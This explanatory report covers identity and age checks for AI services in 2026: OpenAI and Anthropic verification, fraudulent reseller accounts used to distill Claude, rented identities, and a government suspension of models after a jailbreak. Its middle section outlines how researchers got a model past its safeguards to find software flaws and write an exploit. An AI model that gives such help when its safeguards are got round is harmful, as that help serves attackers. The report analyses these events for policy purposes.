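The table compares three schemes as the companies described them between August and November 2026. It draws mainly on OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI's help page for its cybersecurity programme, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Persona is the identity-checking company that Discord tested after its 2025 data breach.

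| | OpenAI: developers | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber (individuals) | Anthropic: Claude accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Trigger | Request for certain models, features or programmes | Request for fewer refusals on security work | Certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, safety or legal reasons |
| Evidence | Physical government photo ID, sometimes a selfie | Government ID, plus signals such as the state of the device | Physical government photo ID, sometimes a selfie |
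| Who handles the images | Persona, according to users | Persona | Persona |
| Storage time | No figure on the help page | No figure on the help page | Anthropic decides; no figure on the help page |
| After a refusal | New attempt or appeal only if the process offers one | New attempt only if the process offers one | Several attempts, then a help form; separate appeal against a ban |

Both companies' general identity checks reject digital identity cards and driving licences stored on a phone, along with scans, screenshots and photocopies. Neither company explains why, but the likely reason is that the checks rely on photographs, and a licence on a phone screen is easy to imitate in a photograph. Software that reads a digital licence directly could check the issuer's electronic signature, which is much harder to forge, and could request a single attribute such as age. Because the companies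 require the physical document, they or their vendor receive a name, birth date and document number even when only one of these matters.

### Developers and ChatGPT users

OpenAI first required identity checks for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through its API, which lets customers' own software send requests to a model. OpenAI said the check was meant to reduce unsafe use. Singh (2025) reported that one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. By August 2026, OpenAI had tightened the limit to one account or organisation per person, and it may block access after repeated attempts.

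Some companies must also pass a business check, for which they supply a legal name, an address, a registration or tax number, and sometimes proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. OpenAI may compare these with official records. That catches invented companies, but the shell-company experiment of 2012 showed how easily a buyer could obtain a real company without identifying its real owner.

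OpenAI's support staff cannot override a refusal or explain a particular decision. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer described completing the document and selfie steps, seeing a success message, and then finding the account marked as rejected with no way to try again. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, another developer blamed a mismatch between a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese and an account in English. The developer had since changed the account to match the name on a passport, but could not submit the passport.

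A strict limit on attempts makes sense against people who sell verified accounts, but it leaves an honest applicant stuck if the software misreads a document. NIST recommends trained staff for such cases. The two forum posts illustrate this problem, but they are too few to show how common such errors are.

Ordinary ChatGPT users are more likely to face an age check. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated whether a user is a minor from how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave, according to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. ChatGPT filters some content for users it classifies as minors. An adult mistaken for a minor can lift the filter with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the region. Most adults therefore never have to show a document, but this method requires OpenAI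 to analyse every user's habits.

### Fewer refusals for security researchers

Security researchers ask AI models to find weaknesses in software so they can be fixed, but attackers make the same requests, so models refuse many of them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program reduces refusals for approved users. It began with automated identity checks in February 2026, and OpenAI later added levels for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

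An attacker can have a valid passport, so OpenAI treats the identity check as one part of a wider decision. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company must first complete a business check with Persona, and OpenAI then reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two main levels. Approved users at the lower level, Blue, get fewer refusals from the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the ordinary safeguards stay on for the more capable Astra. The higher level, Red, needs a separate approval and reduces refusals on Astra as well. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs yet another approval and works only from approved internet addresses.

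OpenAI has also dealt with the weakness of checking identity only once. It requires individual members to log in with a passkey stored on a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. The requirement began on 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, though OpenAI's help page gave existing members until 1 October. The secret that proves the login never leaves the device, so a thief who tricks a member out of a password still cannot get in. A member who turns the protection off loses the special access and must go through the identity check again.

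The key ties the account to an object that can change hands, so a member could rent out an approved account by lending the key with it. The measure therefore protects members from account theft much better than it protects OpenAI from dishonest members. Account recovery includes a 48-hour wait, and a member who loses every login method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently.

OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue members after correcting a technical fault in the programme's verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. It did not say how many people lost access or whether the fault had let in ineligible people.

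### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's identity checks at first applied to a few uses of Claude, as Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April. By August it had added checks on businesses, which must give a legal name, an address, a registration number and an individual's identity document.

Persona collects and holds the pictures. Anthropic says it does not copy them, but its staff can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the pictures. Some services that Ofcom questioned about age checks gave storage times, and a figure from Anthropic would let users judge the risk. Appeals probably lengthen the storage time, because reviewers cannot look at pictures that Persona has deleted.

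Anthropic can still ban an account after its user passes the identity check. In June 2026, *Identity verification on Claude* listed four reasons why this might happen: repeated breaches of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, opening the account from an unsupported location, and being under 18. By August the page mentioned only the first two, as examples, so users looking for an explanation had less information. Anthropic may still apply the other two.

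### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

The best evidence of large-scale evasion predates Anthropic's identity checks. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which Anthropic published on 23 February 2026, reported that three Chinese AI laboratories had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The laboratories wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distill Claude.

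MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges (almost four-fifths of the total), Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The laboratories reached Claude through resellers that run large numbers of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. If those accounts are among the 24,000, a single business ran most of the total, and many of its customers may just have wanted a chatbot that Anthropic doesn't sell in their country.

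The exchanges average about 690 per account (16.55 million ÷ 24,000). A programmer who uses Claude heavily could produce that many, so an average account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. It describes a pattern in which hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of one request, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Internet addresses and technical details of the requests helped it trace the accounts to the laboratories. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, so Anthropic identified people through monitoring, without asking them for a passport.

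These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company had a policy interest in them because it supports export controls on chips and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those controls. It said it had traced each campaign to a laboratory with "high confidence", and that industry partners had seen the same behaviour in some cases. It published no estimate of how many accounts it had missed.

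### Which evasions an identity check would have stopped

Checking every new account would have raised the resellers' costs, but it would have helped most by making monitoring easier. Under OpenAI's present limit of one account per person, 24,000 accounts would have needed 24,000 willing people, or at least their documents and faces. Under its original 90-day rule, a year-long operation would have needed about 6,000. A reseller with only 500 people would have had to push some 33,000 exchanges through each account to serve the same three laboratories, and such busy accounts are much easier to spot.

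After the campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it described as the routes that fraudsters exploit most. The resellers had also reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, which a check on Claude's own website would not cover. OpenAI has closed this gap for Daybreak by requiring its own approval even for customers who connect through Amazon's cloud.

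Rented identities can pass both the document check and the selfie check because the document and the selfie are genuine. In November 2026, Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) described a trade in which citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan pass Claude's check on behalf of Russian users. Middlemen charge the users 4,000 to 5,000 roubles. The report relies on a Telegram channel and does not say how many accounts are involved. It adds that the buyers may still lose their accounts. If an account is linked to the person who passed the check, Anthropic's records name an innocent labourer as its user, which could mislead anyone who later investigates the account.

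Resold access is even harder to address with identity checks. A reseller with one properly verified account can pass on requests from any number of customers, and Anthropic sees only the reseller. Banks face the same difficulty when a customer moves money for other people.

Thieves can also take over an account that has already passed an identity check. A developer's software logs in with an access key, a long string of characters that works like a password, and anyone who copies the key can use the account at the developer's expense. A stronger check at sign-up cannot prevent this, and a thief may prefer a verified account because it has access to stronger models. Hardware passkeys protect a person's login but not a key stored in a program. With OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber, a stolen key would fail from any address not on the list.

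Identity checks work best against people who need many accounts, and poorly against someone who needs one good account and can borrow, rent or steal it. This is a problem for AI companies, whose worst fears include a single person planning an attack.

### The dispute over face data

In June 2026 Anthropic emailed users about a new privacy policy that covers identity checks and took effect on 8 July. The policy applies to consumer accounts but not to business plans or the developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. It allows the company to collect an image of an identity document, a photograph or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates". These are measurements that software takes from a picture of a face to compare one face with another.

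Users objected, and Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* noted that Persona had only recently been part of the controversy over Discord's checks. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that some jurisdictions may regard the templates as biometric data. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* explains that European data protection law puts biometric data in a special category with stricter rules, and that an Illinois biometric privacy law covers face templates. Users raised similar objections to ChatGPT's checks that month. Wallstreetcn quoted comments on a screenshot of ChatGPT's request for a document and a selfie. One person compared it to opening a bank account, and another suggested switching at once to a model that runs on the user's own computer.

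Anthropic's spokesman, Michael Aciman, said that the change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The check would let them appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*. By this explanation, the check helps people who would otherwise lose their accounts, which is a fair argument in the case of flagged users who are innocent and don't mind showing a passport.

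Anthropic's help page describes a wider scheme, however, in which it can also ask users for identification when they use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. The number of people checked may still be small, but the policy does not limit it. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* pointed out that the policy does not specify what will trigger a check. Wallstreetcn also quoted Anthropic as expecting to check users in more situations as Claude takes on more complex tasks.

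The questions about storing and reusing the data are more serious than the objection to any use of faces, because without comparing the face to the document, anyone holding a stolen passport could pass. In June, Anthropic said on its page that it used verification data only to confirm who users are and to meet safety and legal obligations, but the same page allowed Persona to use the data to improve Persona's own fraud prevention. By August, Anthropic had changed the wording so that its partners could use the data only to provide and support "verification and fraud prevention". The plural "partners" suggests that companies other than Persona may also handle the data.

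### Russian passports

Complaints from Russian users came in two waves. From 1 October 2026, people in Russia reported that Anthropic had blocked their accounts because of suspicious signals, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Those who complained included a manager at the Russian internet company Yandex and a customer who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so the blocks were consistent with its published rules.

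The second wave is harder to explain. Users living outside Russia said that Anthropic banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport to Persona. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before it suspended him. Russians in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One published a letter that mentioned "a large number of signals" without specifying them, and another said that his appeal had failed.

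Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that Anthropic's list of supported regions had not changed between May and November, despite reports in Russia of a new ban. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its report on 29 October. The list does not mention citizenship. The rules bar people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered in one (including their employees abroad), and companies in which people or organisations from such regions hold a controlling stake.

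Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that there was no independently verified evidence that a Russian passport is enough to cause a ban, and that nobody had authenticated the letter. Anthropic may have banned some of these people for working for a Russian company, or for opening or using their accounts in Russia before moving. People who passed the check with a Russian passport would have had no reason to post about it. But several users said they were banned right after the upload, which suggests that the document mattered, if only as the last of several signals.

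Some Chinese passport holders passed the check, though China is also unsupported. This suggests that Anthropic does not automatically ban citizens of every unsupported country, but it could still be stricter with Russian citizens. Meduza also reported bans on people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere. If those bans are typical, Anthropic may be treating a passport as evidence of where someone lives unless another document contradicts it.

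A passport is poor evidence of whether someone may use Claude, because it proves citizenship, while Anthropic's rules depend on location, employer and ownership. A Russian living in Auckland and one living in Moscow can hold the same kind of passport. A New Zealand driving licence might have been better evidence. Anthropic's help page lists driving licences from most countries as acceptable, but it doesn't mention that the choice of document could matter. If the man in New Zealand had no link to a Russian employer and had never used Claude from Russia, refusing him was wrong under Anthropic's own published rules.

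### A company's rule and a state's law

Courts struck down South Korea's comment rule and Mexico's phone register for violating constitutional rights. A person whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away usually cannot bring that kind of case, because constitutional rights mainly restrain governments. A company can generally set its own terms and choose its customers without showing that its identity check is the least restrictive way to prevent abuse.

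Other laws still apply. A customer who has paid for a month may have a claim under contract or consumer law, and some countries forbid businesses to discriminate by nationality or national origin. Data protection law limits what a company may do with a face template, whether or not a government ordered the check. Anthropic's policy describes verification as something users choose to do, but the choice is not entirely free if refusing means losing the account. Claude users still have more choice than people had under Mexico's register, where refusing meant having no phone, because they can switch to a competitor. Switching to OpenAI would do little for someone who objects to Persona, since OpenAI uses it too.

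Because no law requires these checks, OpenAI and Anthropic can decide whether to publish figures on them, whereas British law lets Ofcom demand figures on age checks. The companies can also tighten, loosen or abandon a check quickly, without a vote or a court case, so bad rules and good safeguards may both disappear faster than they would if they were law.

Anthropic says it shares verification data when valid legal process requires it. An investigator with a court order may therefore obtain the name behind an account, even though no law required the company to ask for it.

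The distinction between a company's decision and the government's is less clear when officials ask the company to restrict its customers. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol at the request of President Trump's administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). American courts can treat a private decision as the government's own if officials coerced the company into it, but a request is usually not enough. A customer whom OpenAI turned away would therefore have to show that the company had no real choice, and the company and the officials would hold most of the evidence.

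## Government orders and bills on who may use a model, 2026

On 12 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering that no foreign person have access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June.

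Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

### The jailbreak

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model gives answers its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

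The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), summarises it. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that it could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, citing only anonymous sources, reports that the government may also have feared that a group linked to China would reach Mythos's abilities through Fable.

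Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat these tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an alert from the law firm Spencer Fane.

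A harder question is how much warning should justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. An official who shares that expectation could reasonably treat a small bypass as an early warning of a large one. Anthropic replied that nobody could release a frontier model under such a standard, because every model can be jailbroken to some extent. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak, since withdrawing one model does little if an attacker can get the same help from several others. The government has not published its own technical assessment, though four members of the House requested one in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

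Nationality had little to do with the danger, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order sorted people by nationality because the law available to Commerce was export law, which restricts what goes to foreigners.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. In the letter, Commerce cited its power to put interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against exports likely to reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Extending that rule to every foreign person in every country was unprecedented, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

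Export law also has a "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the rule fits, because Fable users receive the model's answers but never its weights, the trained numbers that would let someone run a copy. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival rebuild much of a model from its answers alone. The essay counters that the rule does not cover compiled software, even though an expert can recover the source code from it with much work.

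Commerce's earlier advice that remote computing is not an export also counts against the order. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks the order's legal basis is at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. That argument better supports blocking those answers than blocking the whole model. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave the company most of what it was asking for.

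### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but American customers lost access too. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance" and did not mention any difficulty determining users' nationalities.

Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and Mayer Brown later attributed a similar announcement to the company. Anthropic gave its own explanation on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", which is a narrower claim than being unable to verify nationality at all. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

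This was a blanket withdrawal, like Microsoft's exclusion of Korean minors from Minecraft. But Microsoft let adults keep playing, while Anthropic also cut off the people the order allowed to use the models.

### What proof of nationality would have taken

With more notice, Anthropic could have tried to check everyone, but it would have needed information that names and internet addresses don't reveal.

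The order applied to "foreign persons", which in law excludes permanent residents as well as citizens. A French engineer with a green card could have used Fable 5, but her French colleague on a temporary visa could not. A check of passports alone would have wrongly refused the green card holder. Wichita State University's *Export Control Status Verification* asks for proof such as a US passport, an official birth certificate, naturalisation papers or a green card. The driving licence that most Americans carry isn't enough, because in most states it does not show citizenship, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out. Anthropic's existing document checks accepted licences and covered only some accounts, and one of its engineers said the checks had nothing to do with the ban.

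The user's location may have mattered too. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter covered both sending the model abroad and releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. On that reading, an American on holiday in Paris would also have needed a licence. Only citizens and permanent residents physically in the United States would have been unaffected by the order, and a VPN can make someone abroad appear to be there.

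Anthropic's staff would have been the easiest users to check, because American employers already inspect documents when they hire. But excluding foreign staff could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault, as Rozenshtein notes.

Business customers would have been harder to check because their software sends requests to the model, sometimes without anyone typing them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the duty could apply to foreign employees, contractors and affiliates who used the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Each customer would have had to check its own people, and Anthropic would have had to rely on what the customer reported.

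Consumers would have been the largest group. Suppose that 10 million Americans wanted to use Fable 5 and the software rejected 11% of them at the first attempt, the rate at NIST's error limits. About 1.1 million eligible people would have needed a second try or a human reviewer, not counting those who had no passport and could not find a birth certificate. Anthropic would also have acquired records of the citizenship or immigration status of millions of people, which an authority could later want for other purposes.

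Even a perfect check would have covered only the person logging in. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, notes that the order did not stop an American from putting a question to the model and forwarding the answer abroad. The article also calls compliance "completely impossible", which goes too far, since universities and defence companies routinely check export status, though only for a few thousand people they already know.

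### How access returned

The Commerce Department first relaxed the order on 26 June, when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone for four more days.

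On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to a hearing or appeal.

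None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to check who its users are. The technical remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The controls therefore ended with a change in what the model will answer for all users. This burdens honest programmers of every nationality, but it also works against American attackers, whom the original order would have let through.

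Reporting malicious activity still depends on keeping data about users. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study and stop jailbreaks. Customers therefore give up some privacy even without having to show identity documents.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The dispute is over whether it is still fair to describe the arrangement as voluntary.

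Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime on 26 June, citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reached the same conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The paper quotes OpenAI as saying it was starting with a few trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. OpenAI accepted the delay but wrote that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

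However, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets the order's disclaimer as a rejection of an approval agency for AI like the one for medicines. It adds that the order still creates what such an agency would need, a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous.

The 12 June letter explicitly imposed a licence requirement, though formally only for foreign users. Since 30 June no published rule has required developers to get permission, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its main product at 90 minutes' notice has good reason to wait for it. This seems to be licensing in practice for the largest American developers, although the evidence comes from only two companies over a few weeks. If a developer released a model over officials' objections and faced no consequences, that would be strong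 evidence against this view.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Adam Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he worries about who gets onto the lists. Under secret rules, he writes, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other's. An identity check wouldn't help a user whom officials left off such a list, because the refusal doesn't depend on anything the user could prove.

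### Who is left outside

Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, develops this objection for countries other than the United States. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, she accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, in which vetted experts receive more capable versions. But she objects that labs and governments set the tiers without publishing criteria or giving any recourse to people who are refused access. She considers "trusted partner" a political label used in place of a technical one. She contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office may also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law.

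On exclusion, she argues that allied governments and companies have now seen that they can lose a frontier model overnight. She expects them to respond by building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many open-weight models are Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. This displacement of whole countries to other models would leave Washington with less influence over how people use AI.

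The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is limited so far. Hurel gives no count of customers or governments that moved because of the order, and some of her examples predate it, such as Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that Chile's president announced in February 2026. The 18-day interruption may have strengthened governments' existing plans without changing many of them. RUSI's case will be stronger if the lists of trusted partners become permanent, because a government that knows it is excluded has to plan for that.

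### Bills before Congress

Congress passed none of the measures described so far. The pending bills deal with different parts of the problem, and only one of the three below contains a check on users.

| Bill | Check on users | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Age check for AI companions | Senate committee reported an amended text, 11 May 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | None described, but limits on foreign users would need one | House passed it, January 2026 |
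| FRONTIER Act | None in its duties on developers | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |

Senator Josh Hawley and others introduced the *GUARD Act* in the US Senate in October 2025. The first version required an account and an age check for every AI chatbot. The Judiciary Committee's version requires them only for an "AI companion", a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction with the user. To meet the definition, the chatbot must also show affection, take part in emotional disclosures, or present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

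Providers would have to bar under-18s from companions. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, they would freeze every existing companion account until its owner had proved they were an adult. That resembles what happened to Fable users in June, except that providers would have half a year to prepare. They would also have to repeat the check periodically, which deals with accounts that change hands.

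The check establishes age, so a provider doesn't need to learn the user's name. The provider could accept an identity document, or age information that a bank, an app store or the maker of a phone's operating system already holds from an earlier document check. A typed birth date would not be enough. Providers could keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary and could not sell it, and each violation could cost them up to $250,000. The bill doesn't require them to offer appeals or to report how many adults they refuse, so Americans would have even less information about wrongful refusals than the British do.

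The bill's effect depends largely on how providers read the definition. Because people also confide in general assistants, a cautious company might check every user. Another might train its chatbot to avoid anything resembling friendship, which would remove the duty to check users. The bill could also face a constitutional challenge, since many conversations with a companion chatbot contain none of the sexual material at issue in *Paxton*.

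The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority over foreigners' remote use of technology that export rules already control. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both cite it as a sign that Commerce lacked that authority in June. The act would strengthen the legal basis for another order like the one Anthropic received, but providers would still have to find out which users are foreign.

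Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the four members who had written to Lutnick in June, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later adjustments to the model. Large developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and hire an independent auditor every year. Commerce would license outside organisations to assess whether the very largest developers' precautions are adequate. The duties on developers concern how they build and release a model, regardless of who uses it. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a capable model trained with less computation could fall outside the rules.

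Any of the three bills that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

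## Proposals for narrower checks, and the limit set by open-weight models

A narrower check would have asked the Russian Claude user in New Zealand for proof of residence instead of his passport. Cryptographers have been designing ways to prove a single fact, such as residence, for about 25 years, and the European Union now wants to put one on every citizen's phone. Other proposals would prove only that an account belongs to a distinct human, or check only people who ask for dangerous functions. None of these proposals can do much to stop someone from downloading a similar model and running it without a check.

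### How a credential proves one fact

A digital credential is a statement about a person with a digital signature attached. EDPS's *Digital identity wallets* (2025), a guide from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes the parties involved. A check of someone's age would go like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks the person's documents, writes the statement "over 18" and signs it with a secret key. Any later change to the statement would spoil the signature.
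2. The person stores the statement in a wallet, which is an app on their phone. The issuer ties the statement to a second secret key held in the phone's hardware, so a copy on another phone doesn't work.
3. A verifier, such as a pornography site, asks for that one fact through a link or a QR code.
4. The person approves the request with a PIN or fingerprint. The phone signs the request with its own key and sends the statement.
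5. The verifier checks both signatures and the expiry date, and looks up the issuer on a list of trusted ones.

The issuer takes no part after the second step, so it does not learn which sites the person visits.

Selective disclosure lets a person show one fact from an identity credential while hiding the rest. The issuer combines each fact with a random number, scrambles the combination with a calculation that is hard to reverse, and signs the list of scrambled values. To prove nationality, the person's digital wallet reveals the nationality, its random number and the signed list. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the result is on the list, but cannot read the other entries.

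However, the list and the signature stay the same each time, so they act as a serial number. Two sites that compare records can tell that they had the same visitor, and an issuer that kept a copy can supply the visitor's name. The EDPS reports that the standards chosen for the EU wallet have this flaw, even though the law behind the wallet requires techniques that prevent such linking when a service does not need to identify the user.

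The serial number can be removed with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications*, the technical design for the EU's age-check app, describes a version in which the phone keeps the signed credential and sends a proof that a particular issuer signed it, that it contains "over 18", that the phone holds the matching key, and that the credential has not expired. The site never receives the signature, so it has nothing to compare with other sites or the issuer.

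According to the EDPS, such proofs remain rare because the secure chips in ordinary phones do not support some of the signature methods involved, other methods need a lot of computation, and many have no agreed standard.

### Europe's wallet and its age-check app

EU law requires each member state to offer a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Using it is voluntary, but public services, very large online platforms and many companies must accept it when they ask users to identify themselves. By mid-September only three of the 27 countries had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still writing the certification requirements.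 Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

The European Commission had a smaller app built, which proves only age, to fill the gap until the wallets arrive. According to the Commission's *The EU approach to age verification*, the app has been ready for countries to customise since 15 April 2026. The Commission recommends that all of them introduce age checks by the end of that year. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first to plan national versions.

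A user enrols with a national digital identity, through a bank or phone company, or by scanning a passport. The specification recommends that the issuer then send 30 proofs, each good for one use and valid for at most three months. Because no two proofs share a signature, sites cannot match them, although an issuer that kept copies could. A user who had to show a proof every day would run out in a month and apparently have to enrol again, so sites have a reason to remember who has passed. The specification recommends zero-knowledge proofs but does not require them.

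The plans reach beyond pornography. The EU also wants to ban under-13s from social media and use the app to enforce the ban, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) describes a proposed EU KIDS Act that would extend age checks to AI services and make the wallet the long-term method. The app's designers focused on proving that someone is over 18, and they note that a lower age needs its own way to enrol. A 13-year-old is much less likely than an adult to have a bank account or a phone contract.

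### Borrowed proofs

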